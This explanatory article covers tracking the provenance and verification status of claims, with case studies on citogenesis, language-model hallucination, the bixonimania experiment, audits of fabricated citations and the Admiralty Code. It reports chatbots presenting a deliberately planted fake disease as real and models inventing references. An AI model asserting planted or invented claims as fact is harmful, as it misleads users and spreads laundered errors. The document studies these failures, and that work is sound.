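# Tracking Provenance and Verification Status in Knowledge Made by People and AI

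## What provenance and verification status record

Provenance is the record of who or what produced a claim, from which inputs, and who has handled it since. Verification status is the record of which checks a claim has had, who did them, and what they found; "none" is a valid entry. Organisations need both records when their staff and AI systems write reports, papers and software together, because the wording of a finished sentence rarely shows where it came from or whether anyone checked it.

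Provenance and verification status are separate, though people tend to assume that somebody has checked what a person wrote and that nobody has checked what an AI system wrote. Suppose a town library's annual report contains two figures. An AI system drafted the sentence saying that the library had 41,200 visits last year, and a clerk then confirmed the number against the door counter's log. The director wrote from memory that one resident in three holds a library card, and nobody has compared that figure with the membership list. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, makes the general point that AI generation is no sign that content is untrustworthy, and that a genuine image can mislead when it is taken out of context.

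Provenance still matters to anyone checking a claim. Todd Carpenter, who directs NISO, a standards body for libraries and publishers, argues in its *For AI Systems, Provenance Is Fundamental to Building Knowledge, Trust, and Assessment* (2026) that nobody can verify a claim without a reference to its source. That is slightly too strong, since anyone can redo a sum without knowing who did it first. But it fits the library example, where the clerk finished her check in minutes because she knew which log the number should match.

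A good record lets a reader settle four questions about a claim. For the library's two figures the answers might run like this:

| Question | 41,200 visits | One resident in three holds a card |
|---|---|---|
| What produced the claim? | An AI system, from a spreadsheet of monthly totals | The director, from memory |
| What has happened to it since? | An editor rounded it from 41,187 | Nothing |
| What checks has it had? | The clerk compared it with the door-counter log; they agree | None |
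| Who answers for it? | The director, who signed the report | The director, who signed the report |

Provenance records where a claim came from and what happened to it afterwards, and verification status records how it has been checked. Responsibility is separate from both. The director is responsible for both figures, although she wrote only one of them and checked neither. It is worth writing "none" when nobody has checked a figure, because a blank could also mean that somebody checked it and forgot to note it.

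### How an unchecked claim gains standing

A claim is laundered when it gains standing through copying, summary or citation, without any new evidence or check. Laundering predates AI. On 8 February 2009, the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg was appointed German economy minister, an anonymous Wikipedia user added "Wilhelm" to his ten real given names. According to The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media*, the daily newspaper Bild printed the longer name above its front-page headline the next day, and the news site Spiegel Online ran it too. Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009) reports that Wikipedia's editors removed the false name, but somebody then put it back, citing one of the press stories that had repeated it.

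For a while, then, anyone who compared the encyclopedia with the newspapers would have found that they agreed. Their agreement was no evidence that they were accurate, because the sources were not independent. Two reports are independent when neither derives from the other and they have no common origin.

The prankster knew the name was false, but an honest mistake would have spread in the same way. Whoever restored "Wilhelm" could cite a published news story, which is the kind of support Wikipedia asks for. The journalists are harder to excuse. The Spiegel Online writer had an accurate report from the news agency DPA but relied on Wikipedia anyway, which the magazine later blamed partly on time pressure. Still, each of these people found the name in a source that people generally trust, and saw no sign there of how it had arrived. Wikipedia's public edit history contained a record of the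 name's origin the whole time, but Bild printed the name on its front page without that record.

The pattern is now called "citogenesis", after xkcd's *Citogenesis*, a 2011 web comic in which a rushed writer copies an invented fact about the scroll lock key from Wikipedia. Counting sources is a poor defence against it. In Why Evolution Is True's *Wikipedia is an error multiplier* (2014), a Wikipedia editor describes trying, with a colleague, to verify a term that had its own article. They traced every use they could find outside Wikipedia back to Wikipedia, and the article was deleted. The editor adds that whole websites copy the encyclopedia and so seem to confirm its errors independently. Researchers have also formally described laundering among AI agents that summarise and store notes for one another.

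### Fluent text and invented references

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, none of it labeled true or false, in a stage called pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses pet photographs to explain the consequence. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs because the pictures share patterns, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from a photograph. Spelling follows patterns, so large models rarely misspell. An obscure date follows no pattern, but a model trained on thousands of dates can still produce one that looks right. The usual term for such plausible but false output is "hallucination".

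*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that explanation, reports that three popular chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and gave three different answers, none with the right title or year. The paper also proves that error-free training text would not eliminate the problem. The proof treats the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and tests it on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements, provided that possible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Models classify arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, poorly. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there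 exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A scholarly reference combines the two kinds of material. Its form (authors, year, title, journal) follows regular patterns, as spelling does, but who published which title in which year is arbitrary, like a birthday. We would therefore expect invented references to look just like real ones, and audits have found many invented references in published papers.

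Later training could teach a model to decline when the answer is uncertain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, since most give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". OpenAI gives an example that compares two of its models on a test of short factual questions. If only right answers count, o4-mini beats the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24% to 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and almost never declined, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and declined the other 52%.

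Models have improved since. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a significant drop in hallucinations for the OpenAI model of that name. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) places Google's model first on the firm's test of knowledge and hallucination, and Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, calls it the least likely to hallucinate on the benchmarks. Such results describe a model's average behaviour, so they help a reader decide how far to trust the model but cannot show which of its sentences are wrong.

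How much a model can report about its sources depends on how it works. A base model, as NISO's letter points out, draws on its training text too diffusely to attribute a particular fact to a particular document. A retrieval system, which looks up documents and then writes from them, can keep a link between a statement and a document. That link records only provenance. It shows where the system looked, but someone still has to read the document to find out whether it supports the statement.

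Text that is easy to produce also makes some of readers' old habits less reliable. *The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) puts the cost of producing one more piece of convincing disinformation close to zero. A detailed page with references was once weak evidence that somebody had spent time on the subject, and five such pages suggested that five people had. Neither inference is safe now. Marchal and colleagues warn that AI agents could generate content that seems to come from several independent sources. They also describe a case in which nobody lies, where an agent compiling a report on market sentiment picks up a fictional story about a company's collapse from social media and passes it on as news, and other AI systems then repeat it.

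### Hashes, signatures and the unit of marking

Schemes for keeping such records often use two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. If the hashing method is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. Anyone who noted the hash of the library's report in January can compute it again in June to check whether the file has changed.

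A digital signature shows who made a file, which a hash alone does not. The signer has two matching numbers called keys, one secret and one public. Her software combines the secret key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature was made with the matching secret key for that exact file. If each person or program that alters a document signs the new version, later readers can follow the chain of signatures back through the earlier versions.

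A valid signature shows only that whoever held the secret key signed these exact bytes. Linking the key to a real person takes further assurance. The signature also doesn't show that the contents are true, so the director's guess about library cards would still have a valid one. And because the signature belongs to the file, it doesn't cover a sentence that a journalist retypes from the report.

A mark is more informative when it applies to a single claim than to a whole document. A line on the cover such as "AI tools helped to draft this report" takes almost no work to add, but the reader of the library's report can't tell from it which figure the AI system wrote or which one the clerk checked. Marking each claim with its own origin and checks takes far more work. Somebody has to break the text into statements small enough to check one at a time, and each mark has to stay with its statement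 at every handoff, meaning any step at which one person or system passes the claim to another, often in shortened form. Marchal and colleagues suggest visual markers that would distinguish a statement resting on peer-reviewed consensus from one that a system pieced together from blogs. They also report that some readers ignore detailed explanations, while others trust a system more merely because an explanation is there.

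### Three views of what to record

Few organisations will answer all four questions for every sentence, and people disagree about which answers to insist on.

One view is that recording a text's origin should come first. A program can mark a text as it produces it, with almost no extra work, and if the program later turns out to be faulty, people can use the marks to find everything else it wrote. Guessing the origin afterwards has little support. Loth and colleagues surveyed 21 specialists, who rated software for detecting AI-made content at about 3.4 out of 7, the lowest of five remedies, and preferred provenance standards. The sample is small and the survey concerned deliberate disinformation, so it is stronger evidence against detectors than in favor of marks. Marchal and colleagues want marks to go beyond "AI or not" and record who made a thing, why, and on whose authority. They concede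 that current marking systems cannot handle AI-made content that nobody tagged, and that tracking authorship exposes people to surveillance.

Others would record the checks and ignore the origin, because once the clerk has compared the visits figure with the log, it hardly matters who typed it. A rule that treats all authors alike also gives nobody a reason to hide their use of AI. But checks differ in worth, often because of provenance. If the AI system that drafted a figure also checks it against the same faulty spreadsheet, the record will show a passed check, and only the origin of the figure and of the check reveals that they share a mistake. Some claims would also take too much time or money to check, and for those the origin may be all a reader has to go on.

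A third group would attach a named person to every claim and let that person decide how to check it. Unlike an AI system, that person can lose their job or have to pay damages, so they have a reason to check the claim before signing. The record needs to contain only their name. This works as long as the person can read everything they sign. AI systems can produce far more text than one person can examine, and if someone signs more than they can read, their name shows who is responsible for errors but not that the claims were checked.

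In the library, a mark of AI origin would put a warning on the visits figure, which the clerk has checked, but not on the card figure, which nobody has checked. With a record of checks, readers would know to doubt the card figure instead. The director's signature covers both figures equally, but signing gives her a reason to open the membership list before the report goes out. If the spreadsheet of monthly totals later proved faulty, people would need the record of origin to find every other figure drawn from it.

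## An invented disease and invented references in the literature

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eyelid disease called bixonimania and began posting about it online. Her documents stated that the work was made up, whereas readers had to search Wikipedia's edit history to find out where zu Guttenberg's extra "Wilhelm" came from. Chatbots still described bixonimania as a real condition, and a medical journal published a paper that called it an emerging one. Most of the texts are public, so a reader can trace the claim from one source to the next and see where the warnings were left out.

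### From blog posts to a medical journal

Osmanovic Thunström taught students how developers build language models, and found that few of them understood it. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying public web pages since 2007. She wanted an example that students could trace from a passing mention on the web to a chatbot's answer. She expected universities and named researchers to carry more weight as sources than companies, so she invented a university and a researcher. She also put the word "bixonimania" on several sites to make it look better established.

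According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting by Nature, her team put out two blog posts on Medium and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). All four came from one team, so they were not independent of each other.

The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, appeared on Preprints.org on 26 April 2024. Its results section reports that a program detected the disease with 92% accuracy, then describes this as impressive "as this entire paper is made up". The conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature", and one entry in the reference list ends with "Fictional Reference". The abstract contains no such warning. Someone who read only the abstract would think that bixonimania was a rare disorder affecting about one person in 90,000 and that there was a promising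 way to diagnose it.

The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and is less explicit. It describes a randomised trial of blue light on "fifty made-up individuals" and includes thanks to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery", but no sentence declares the whole paper invented. In the interview, Osmanovic Thunström recalls the two preprints' admissions as if they appeared in one methods section. The difference matters because the journal paper cited only the second preprint.

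Its abstract contains a few clues for specialists. It mentions skin types "Q and Z" on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types numbered I to VI, and it gives blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. Other readers could have noticed the title, which ends in "an RCT with an r-BS design", or the name of the lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which translates as "lying loser". Another clue is in the reference list, which includes a 2023 article about "Bixonimania Management" in the Journal of Cosmetic Dermatology, dated a year before the team began circulating the name. Preprints.org does not appear to have looked up that entry, but it accurately labelled both papers as not peer-reviewed.

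Chatbots soon began describing the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine quotes replies from April 2024, in which Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. The quoted replies included the name and the supposed cause but left out the admissions that the disease was made up and the server's label. Osmanovic Thunström had expected some human or automatic filter to stop the preprints before they reached users, and was surprised that none did.

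Some of those replies answered questions that named bixonimania, and others answered questions about eyelid colour and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

The claim reached a peer-reviewed medical journal, Cureus, on 27 November 2024. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at an Indian hospital. Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. When discussing this result, the doctors described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure" and added that research on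 the mechanism "is underway".

They cited the second preprint, whose abstract is worded more cautiously. In the abstract, the findings "suggest a causative role" for blue light, and further research on the mechanisms "is warranted". They dropped the tentative wording and described the recommended research as already in progress. Smithsonian magazine concludes that scientists who cited the preprints had not read them. That is likely, since the sentence in Cureus could have been written from the abstract alone, but someone may also have skimmed the full text and missed the jokes.

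The warnings left after this handoff were in the reference list, where the entry still included "r-BS design", the lead author's name and a Preprints.org address. The body of the paper showed only a reference number. Cureus published the sentence even though its reviewers and editors had the full entry.

Osmanovic Thunström says the citation then made chatbots treat the disease as better established, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. The paper had added no evidence that the disease exists. Banchhor and colleagues sorted all 250 patients into four recognised types of dark circles, and bixonimania was not one of them. If chatbots did give the claim more weight afterwards, that was a clear case of laundering.

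Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. In its notice, the journal attributes the retraction to "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease", and says its editorial staff no longer trusted the work's "accuracy or provenance". The notice doesn't name the disease or list the references, so a search for "bixonimania" would not find it. The journal filed the notice under the doctors' names, as Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026), *Retraction*, although the editor-in-chief made the decision and the doctors disagree with it.

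Preprints.org left the second preprint up for 23 months. It withdrew the paper on 10 April 2026, three days after Nature's article about the experiment, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". That notice, too, carries the original byline, as Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), *Withdrawn*, so the official record still lists three people who don't exist. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after the Nature article.

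### What the experiment can support

Osmanovic Thunström set out to make a teaching example, and the demonstration had no controls. A controlled version would have included a second invented disease that nobody had written about online. Language models can answer confidently about things they have no information on, as three chatbots did when researchers asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, so a model asked about bixonimania by name might produce a plausible description from the question alone. In other cases, users gave only symptoms and the chatbot supplied the name. The planted texts are a much better explanation for those cases, because it is hard to see where else the word could have come from.

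The effect of the journal citation is less certain. Osmanovic Thunström's account is plausible, but it is an impression. Measuring the effect would have required asking the same chatbots the same questions before and after November 2024 and counting how often the disease came up. She gives no such counts in the interview, and developers were releasing new models throughout that period.

It is also unclear how the texts reached the chatbots. Developers could have included them in the models' training text, or the chatbots could have found them by searching the web while answering. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both possibilities. The replies from April 2024 came within weeks of the first posts, which makes a web search the more likely route, since developers normally finish collecting training text months before they release a model. Later replies could have come by either route, and the answer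 rarely shows which. The route affects how the error can be corrected. If a chatbot found the preprint by searching, the server's withdrawal notice can change its next answer. If the claim is in the training text, it can persist until the developer retrains the model or adds a search that finds the correction.

We also can't tell from one planted disease, chosen to be ridiculous, how often false claims reach the published literature. Osmanovic Thunström hopes that reviewers stopped other papers that cited bixonimania, but she points out that there is no way to know. Errors that nobody planted are a better guide to how often this happens.

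### How many references lead nowhere

Invented references suit this purpose because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. Two teams published large audits in May 2026, which are easy to confuse because each covered about 2.5 million papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined three preprint servers and a sample of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led the other audit, "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers", published as a letter in The Lancet. Columbia Nursing summarises it in *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*.

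| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues, as reported by Columbia Nursing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the papers came from | arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a 10% sample of PubMed Central | PubMed Central's open-access collection |
| Period | January 2020 to August 2025 | January 2023 to 18 February 2026 |
| References examined | 111 million | 97.1 million |
| What they counted | Missing titles beyond the number expected from earlier years | Individual references that they judged fake |
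| Result | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 | 4,046 in 2,810 papers |

Zhao and colleagues extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly work. They found matches for 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were websites or news articles, so the team used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove entries that did not look academic. They then cleaned up badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54% without a match. They looked those up in Google Scholar.

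A title can be missing from every database because of a typing error or because the journal is obscure, so Zhao and colleagues did not treat every missing title as an invention. The share of missing titles was fairly steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. They took that steady share as their method's normal error rate and attributed only the excess to language models. Suppose 10 references in every 1,000 had no match in 2021, and 14 in every 1,000 in 2025. The team would count four of those 14 as invented. The method gives a total for the literature but doesn't identify the invented references, so an editor can't use it to decide which ones to delete.

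By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, which mostly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, and 0.21% on bioRxiv, which covers biology. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. The estimate of 146,932 for all of 2025 assumes that the August trends continued to December, so it can't be precise to six digits.

One of the team's rules probably makes the estimate too low because it can count laundered references as real. When Google Scholar had no clear record of a work, the team still accepted the reference if several papers consistently cited the same title. This is reasonable for an old book that no database has indexed, but an invented title that enough authors have copied would also pass. Zhao and colleagues found a growning number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because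 other papers cite them. An author who looks up a doubtful reference may therefore find an entry for it and take this as confirmation.

The invented references were spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. This is consistent with authors asking a language model for sources, getting a mixture of real and invented ones, and checking some of them. In experiments published between 2023 and 2025, between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references that language models suggested were invented, far above any rate in the audited papers. Authors therefore seem to remove most of the invented references or to take only some of their references from AI. To clean up the literature, someone would have to look up each reference, including those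 in otherwise sound papers, because finding a few dishonest authors would not be enough.

Preprint moderators and journal reviewers catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and found invented references in them at about four and a half times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv were in papers that moderators accepted. Moderators there do not audit reference lists, so they presumably rejected the manuscripts for other reasons, such as poor overall quality.

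To test whether journals catch invented references, the team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions. After peer review, 85.3% of the invented references remained. The sample includes only preprints that were eventually published, so it excludes any that editors rejected because of their references. The most influential tenth of journals had noticeably fewer invented references and the least influential tenth noticeably more, but there was no consistent pattern among the journals in between.

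### Counting references or counting papers

The best-known result of the Lancet audit is that fake references rose from about 4 to about 57 per 10,000 papers between 2023 and early 2026. The number of affected papers is lower because a single paper can contain several fake references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had at least one fake reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 (about 36 in 10,000) in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate therefore rose about tenfold for affected papers and fourteenfold for fake references. Columbia Nursing describes the increase as "more than 12-fold".

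Denominators also change when someone summarises a result. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* that 91% "of 2,564 papers affected" had one or two fake references and 246 had three or more. But 2,564 and 246 add up to 2,810, the total number of affected papers, and 2,564 is 91% of that. The writer evidently mistook the number of papers with one or two fake references for the total. The error is harmless here, but a reader who copied the sentence would repeat the wrong total and cite a reputable source for it.

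CIDRAP also reports a rate of 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles, against 10.6 for other papers. These rates appear to count affected papers, because 2,810 in 2.5 million is about 11 per 10,000. The gap matters more than its size suggests, because doctors and the people who write clinical guidelines often read a review instead of the studies it covers. Topaz told Columbia Nursing that some of the fake references already appear in systematic reviews, and that one paper had 18 fakes among its 30 references.

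At the time of the audit, publishers had acted on about 45 of the affected papers. They had taken no action on the other 98.4%, about 2,765 papers, so readers of those papers would have found no warning. It would be unfair to read this as a refusal to correct the papers, because many were only months old and some publishers may not have known about the problem until the audit.

The two audits give very different pictures of how common invented references are. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, while Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 in more than three years. Part of the difference must come from the standard of proof. Topaz's team used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences, such as shortened titles, and counted only references it judged to be fabricated. Zhao's team counted all missing titles in excess of the earlier rate as invented,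 which works only if ordinary errors stayed as common as before. The estimate would be too high if authors began to cite more obscure sources or if databases fell behind with new publications.

Zhao and colleagues have evidence that much of the excess comes from language models. Papers with more linguistic signs of AI writing had more missing titles, and so did research fields where such signs were common (a correlation of 0.44). This evidence doesn't settle the size of the excess. The Lancet count is safer as a minimum, and the larger estimate is better for showing the trend, which has the same direction in both audits.

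Neither audit observed anyone using a language model. Topaz and colleagues point out that the timing is consistent with language model use, because chatbots became widely available in late 2022 and 2023 and biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. They also name two other possible causes: increased activity by paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers for sale, and changes in which journals the archive indexes. *From existence checking to semantic auditing* traces paper mills back to the 1960s, so they can hardly explain a sudden rise in 2024 by themselves. But they may well use language models now, in which case the two causes overlap.

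### Existence checks and support checks

Both audits measured whether references exist. A program can check this for millions of titles by searching for each one in a database or library. Checking whether a work supports the claim it is cited for requires someone to read both the claim and the source. Doing this at the same scale would require identifying what is claimed in each sentence, obtaining the full text of each source and finding the relevant passage. Zhao and colleagues describe reliable methods for this as still under development. They also believe that real sources cited for claims they don't support are more common than invented ones.

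Even the simpler check needs more than two possible results. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models that answered questions about orthodontics, uses three. A reference is "verified" if a database returned a record, "non-retrievable" if every search finished and found nothing, and "not assessed" if a search failed for technical reasons. A non-retrievable reference may still be real, because no database covers everything. The researchers recorded a digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent code that a publisher registers for an article, as absent only if two separate services both reported that it did not exist. An organisation that records "not found" after a network error would accuse an author of inventing a source without having completed the search for it.

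The bixonimania citation would have passed an existence check, because the preprint was online at the address that Banchhor and colleagues gave. It might also have passed a hasty support check against the abstract, which mentions bixonimania and blue light and calls for more research. A stricter checker would have objected that the abstract does not mention any research in progress. Only someone who read as far as the methods section would have learned that the participants were made up. A record that says only "support checked" doesn't show these differences, so it would help to add which part of the source the checker read.

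A support check also can't establish that the source is right. The preprint's abstract does report that blue light darkened people's eyelids, so citing it for that statement would be faithful. To decide whether to believe the preprint, a reader has to judge its authors and data and find out whether anyone has reviewed it.

Journals do sometimes retract papers whose citations do not support their claims. *RETRACTION* (2026), an April notice in Skin Research and Technology, retracts a 2023 study of acne and insulin resistance partly because the references given for the study's rationale did not support the statements they were attached to. The notice also cites a compromised peer review and physiologically implausible values, so it is unclear whether the citation problems alone would have led to retraction.

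Several authors have proposed practical ways to check whether sources support the claims that cite them. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, suggest checking citations in layers, and distinguish fabricated citations from ones that the context does not support. *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* recommends that journals ask authors for a short separate note explaining how their sources support a small number of key factual claims. Reviewers would have a manageable task, and authors could no longer hide a weak claim behind a long list of references. Such a note probably wouldn't have exposed bixonimania, though, because Banchhor and colleagues mentioned it in passing and probably wouldn't have listed it among their key claims. Authors and reviewers check side remarks less carefully, but later writers can still cite them.

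Topaz and colleagues concentrate on whether cited references exist. They want publishers to verify references when authors submit a paper and to screen papers already published. They also want indexing services to add information to each record so that users can judge whether its references are sound. This last proposal comes closest to a record of verification status, because people would see the result of the check wherever they look the paper up.

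### Corrections after publication

A tool can invent a reference even when it starts from a correct record. In July 2026 the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) retracted a paper in which a tool had turned identifiers into false references. An identifier such as a DOI leads to one registered publication, so a program can look it up and copy the authors and title from the register. A tool that skips the lookup can produce a reference that looks just as complete but describes a work that doesn't exist. Keeping the identifier beside the finished reference lets an editor catch the error by looking up the identifier and comparing the two.

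Science has databases for looking up references, and journals with an established way to retract papers. Zhao and colleagues expect invented material to be more common and harder to detect in fields without these, and mention that it has already appeared in government reports and court filings, among other places. When a government report contains invented references, it is usually replaced with a revised version, and its recommendations tend to stay in use.

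Deloitte's Australian firm had to issue such a revision in 2025. The Australian government had paid it about A$440,000 to review an automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte removed the false references and the quotation, disclosed in the new version that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department that commissioned the review said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

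The replacement references did not reassure Rudge. In some places, several real sources had replaced a single invented one, which suggested to him that the original claim had not been based on any particular evidence. The new sources may well support the claim, but if Deloitte looked for them after writing it, the reference list does not show how the reviewers reached their conclusion. Someone who read only the revised report would find that the references exist and would have no reason to ask when they were added.

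In May 2025, the news site NOTUS reported that seven sources cited in the White House's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health did not appear to exist. Officials described the problem as citation and formatting errors, replaced the references and said the report's substance remained the same. That September, the commission that wrote the report published its policy strategy, which built on the corrected version.

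## Grading the source and the information separately: the Admiralty Code

Intelligence officers often pass on unconfirmed reports to readers who will never meet the source. Since the Second World War, many of them have attached a grade such as B2 to each report, in which the letter grades the source and the number grades the information. The system is called the Admiralty Code because the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it, and it is still part of NATO doctrine. SANS, a company that trains cybersecurity staff, explains on its blog that uniform grades let the Admiralty compare reports of the same event that arrived weeks or months apart.

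The two characters stand for independent judgements that people easily confuse. Source reliability is how far a source's record justifies trusting it, and information credibility is how likely a particular report is to be true.

### What the grades mean

*STANAG 2511*, a NATO standard from January 2003, defines the letters by the source's past performance:

| Letter | Label | The source's record |
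|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | Tried and trusted |
| B | Usually reliable | Good so far, with some doubt in any given case |
| C | Fairly reliable | Occasional use, enough for some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Wrong more often than right |
| E | Unreliable | Bad enough to deserve no confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | None, because nobody has used the source before |

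It defines the numbers by how the report compares with what officers already have:

| Number | Label | The report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainly has a different origin from the existing information |
| 2 | Probably true | Is likely in view of earlier reports, but may not be independent of them |
| 3 | Possibly true | Has too little support for a higher grade, but fits the known pattern |
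| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with the known pattern |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier reports or departs sharply from the pattern |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Has nothing to compare it with |

Suppose an informant in a port reports that a ship has unloaded army trucks. A1 would mean that the informant has a long, good record and that someone else with separate knowledge has also reported the trucks. B2 would mean that the informant is usually right and that earlier reports make the story likely, but that those reports might trace back to the same informant. A5 would mean that the informant is trusted but the report contradicts what the officers believe, perhaps from several reports that the port is closed. F6 would mean that the informant is new and the officers know nothing about the port. It works like the entry "none" in a record of checks. It is not the worst grade, since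 nobody has found anything wrong with the source or the story.

The numbers from 3 to 5 measure how well a report fits what officers already think, so a true report of something new can get a poor grade. *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical critique of intelligence methods, gives the example of 1973, when Israeli intelligence ignored human sources who warned that Egypt planned to attack. It also describes the opposite mistake, in which analysts believed trusted sources about mobile weapons laboratories without asking how plausible the story was. Separate grades are useful in both situations. An A5 shows that a good source's report conflicts with what officers already think, whereas a single overall mark would fall in the middle and hide the conflict.

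### How officers use the code

NATO doctrine tells officers to choose the letter and the number independently, but in practice they mostly choose matching pairs. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace analysed in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports carried both grades. Of the grades officers assigned, 87% were matching pairs (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and 74% were B2.

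Matching grades can be right. Good sources tend to send true reports, and as Samet points out, an officer who knows only who sent a report has no better guide to its truth than the source's record. But then the number only repeats the letter, and a reader may mistake it for a second piece of evidence. And if three grades in four are B2, they do little to help a reader choose between reports.

Samet, who worked at the US Army's institute for behavioural research, gave a series of written tasks to army captains who were about to finish an intelligence course. He discarded the results of 12 captains because some of their answers were incoherent, which left 37. In one task he gave them a report's letter and asked how likely each number was, or the other way round. Ten captains answered as if the two grades were independent, which is what the Army's manual implied. The other 27 expected the grades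 to match.

In another task, the captains imagined a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day, and estimated the chance that it was true. They gave an E1 report about a 75% chance on average and an A5 report about 38%. A drop of two letters lowered their estimates about as much as a drop of one number. They disagreed widely about what the labels meant. When told only that a source was "fairly reliable", they gave estimates from 40% to 80%. Yet they ranked the 25 combinations of A to E and 1 to 5 in much the same order. The average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

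Individual captains were not always consistent. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) recount a comparison of captains' probability estimates with their choices of which of two camps the enemy was more likely to attack. A captain's answers were inconsistent if, for example, the captain chose the camp with an A3 report over the one with a C1 report but gave C1 the higher probability. They were ambiguous if the two probabilities were equal. About a third of the cases were inconsistent or ambiguous. However, the captains' average estimates barely changed when they repeated the same task two weeks later.

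### The 2025 experiments

Kelly and colleagues tested 74 intelligence analysts, 52 from Canada and 22 from the UK, and then 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Of the analysts, 62% said they knew the scales, compared with 13% of the public. Participants saw only grades, without any reports. Everyone rated A1, A5, E1 and E5. Some also rated A3 and C1, and the others C5 and E3. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered each question twice, except the one about trustworthiness, so the researchers could measure how closely people repeated their answers.

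Better letters and better numbers both raised the ratings, and the number made more difference when the source was reliable. Kelly and colleagues compared mirror-image grades, such as A5 and E1, to see which scale counted for more. People gave the two scales about equal weight when rating accuracy, informativeness and use, except that analysts rated E1 slightly more accurate than A5. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they gave more weight to the source, analysts in all three pairs of grades and the public in two. Staff who are asked whether a report is "trustworthy" may therefore give their opinion of its author.

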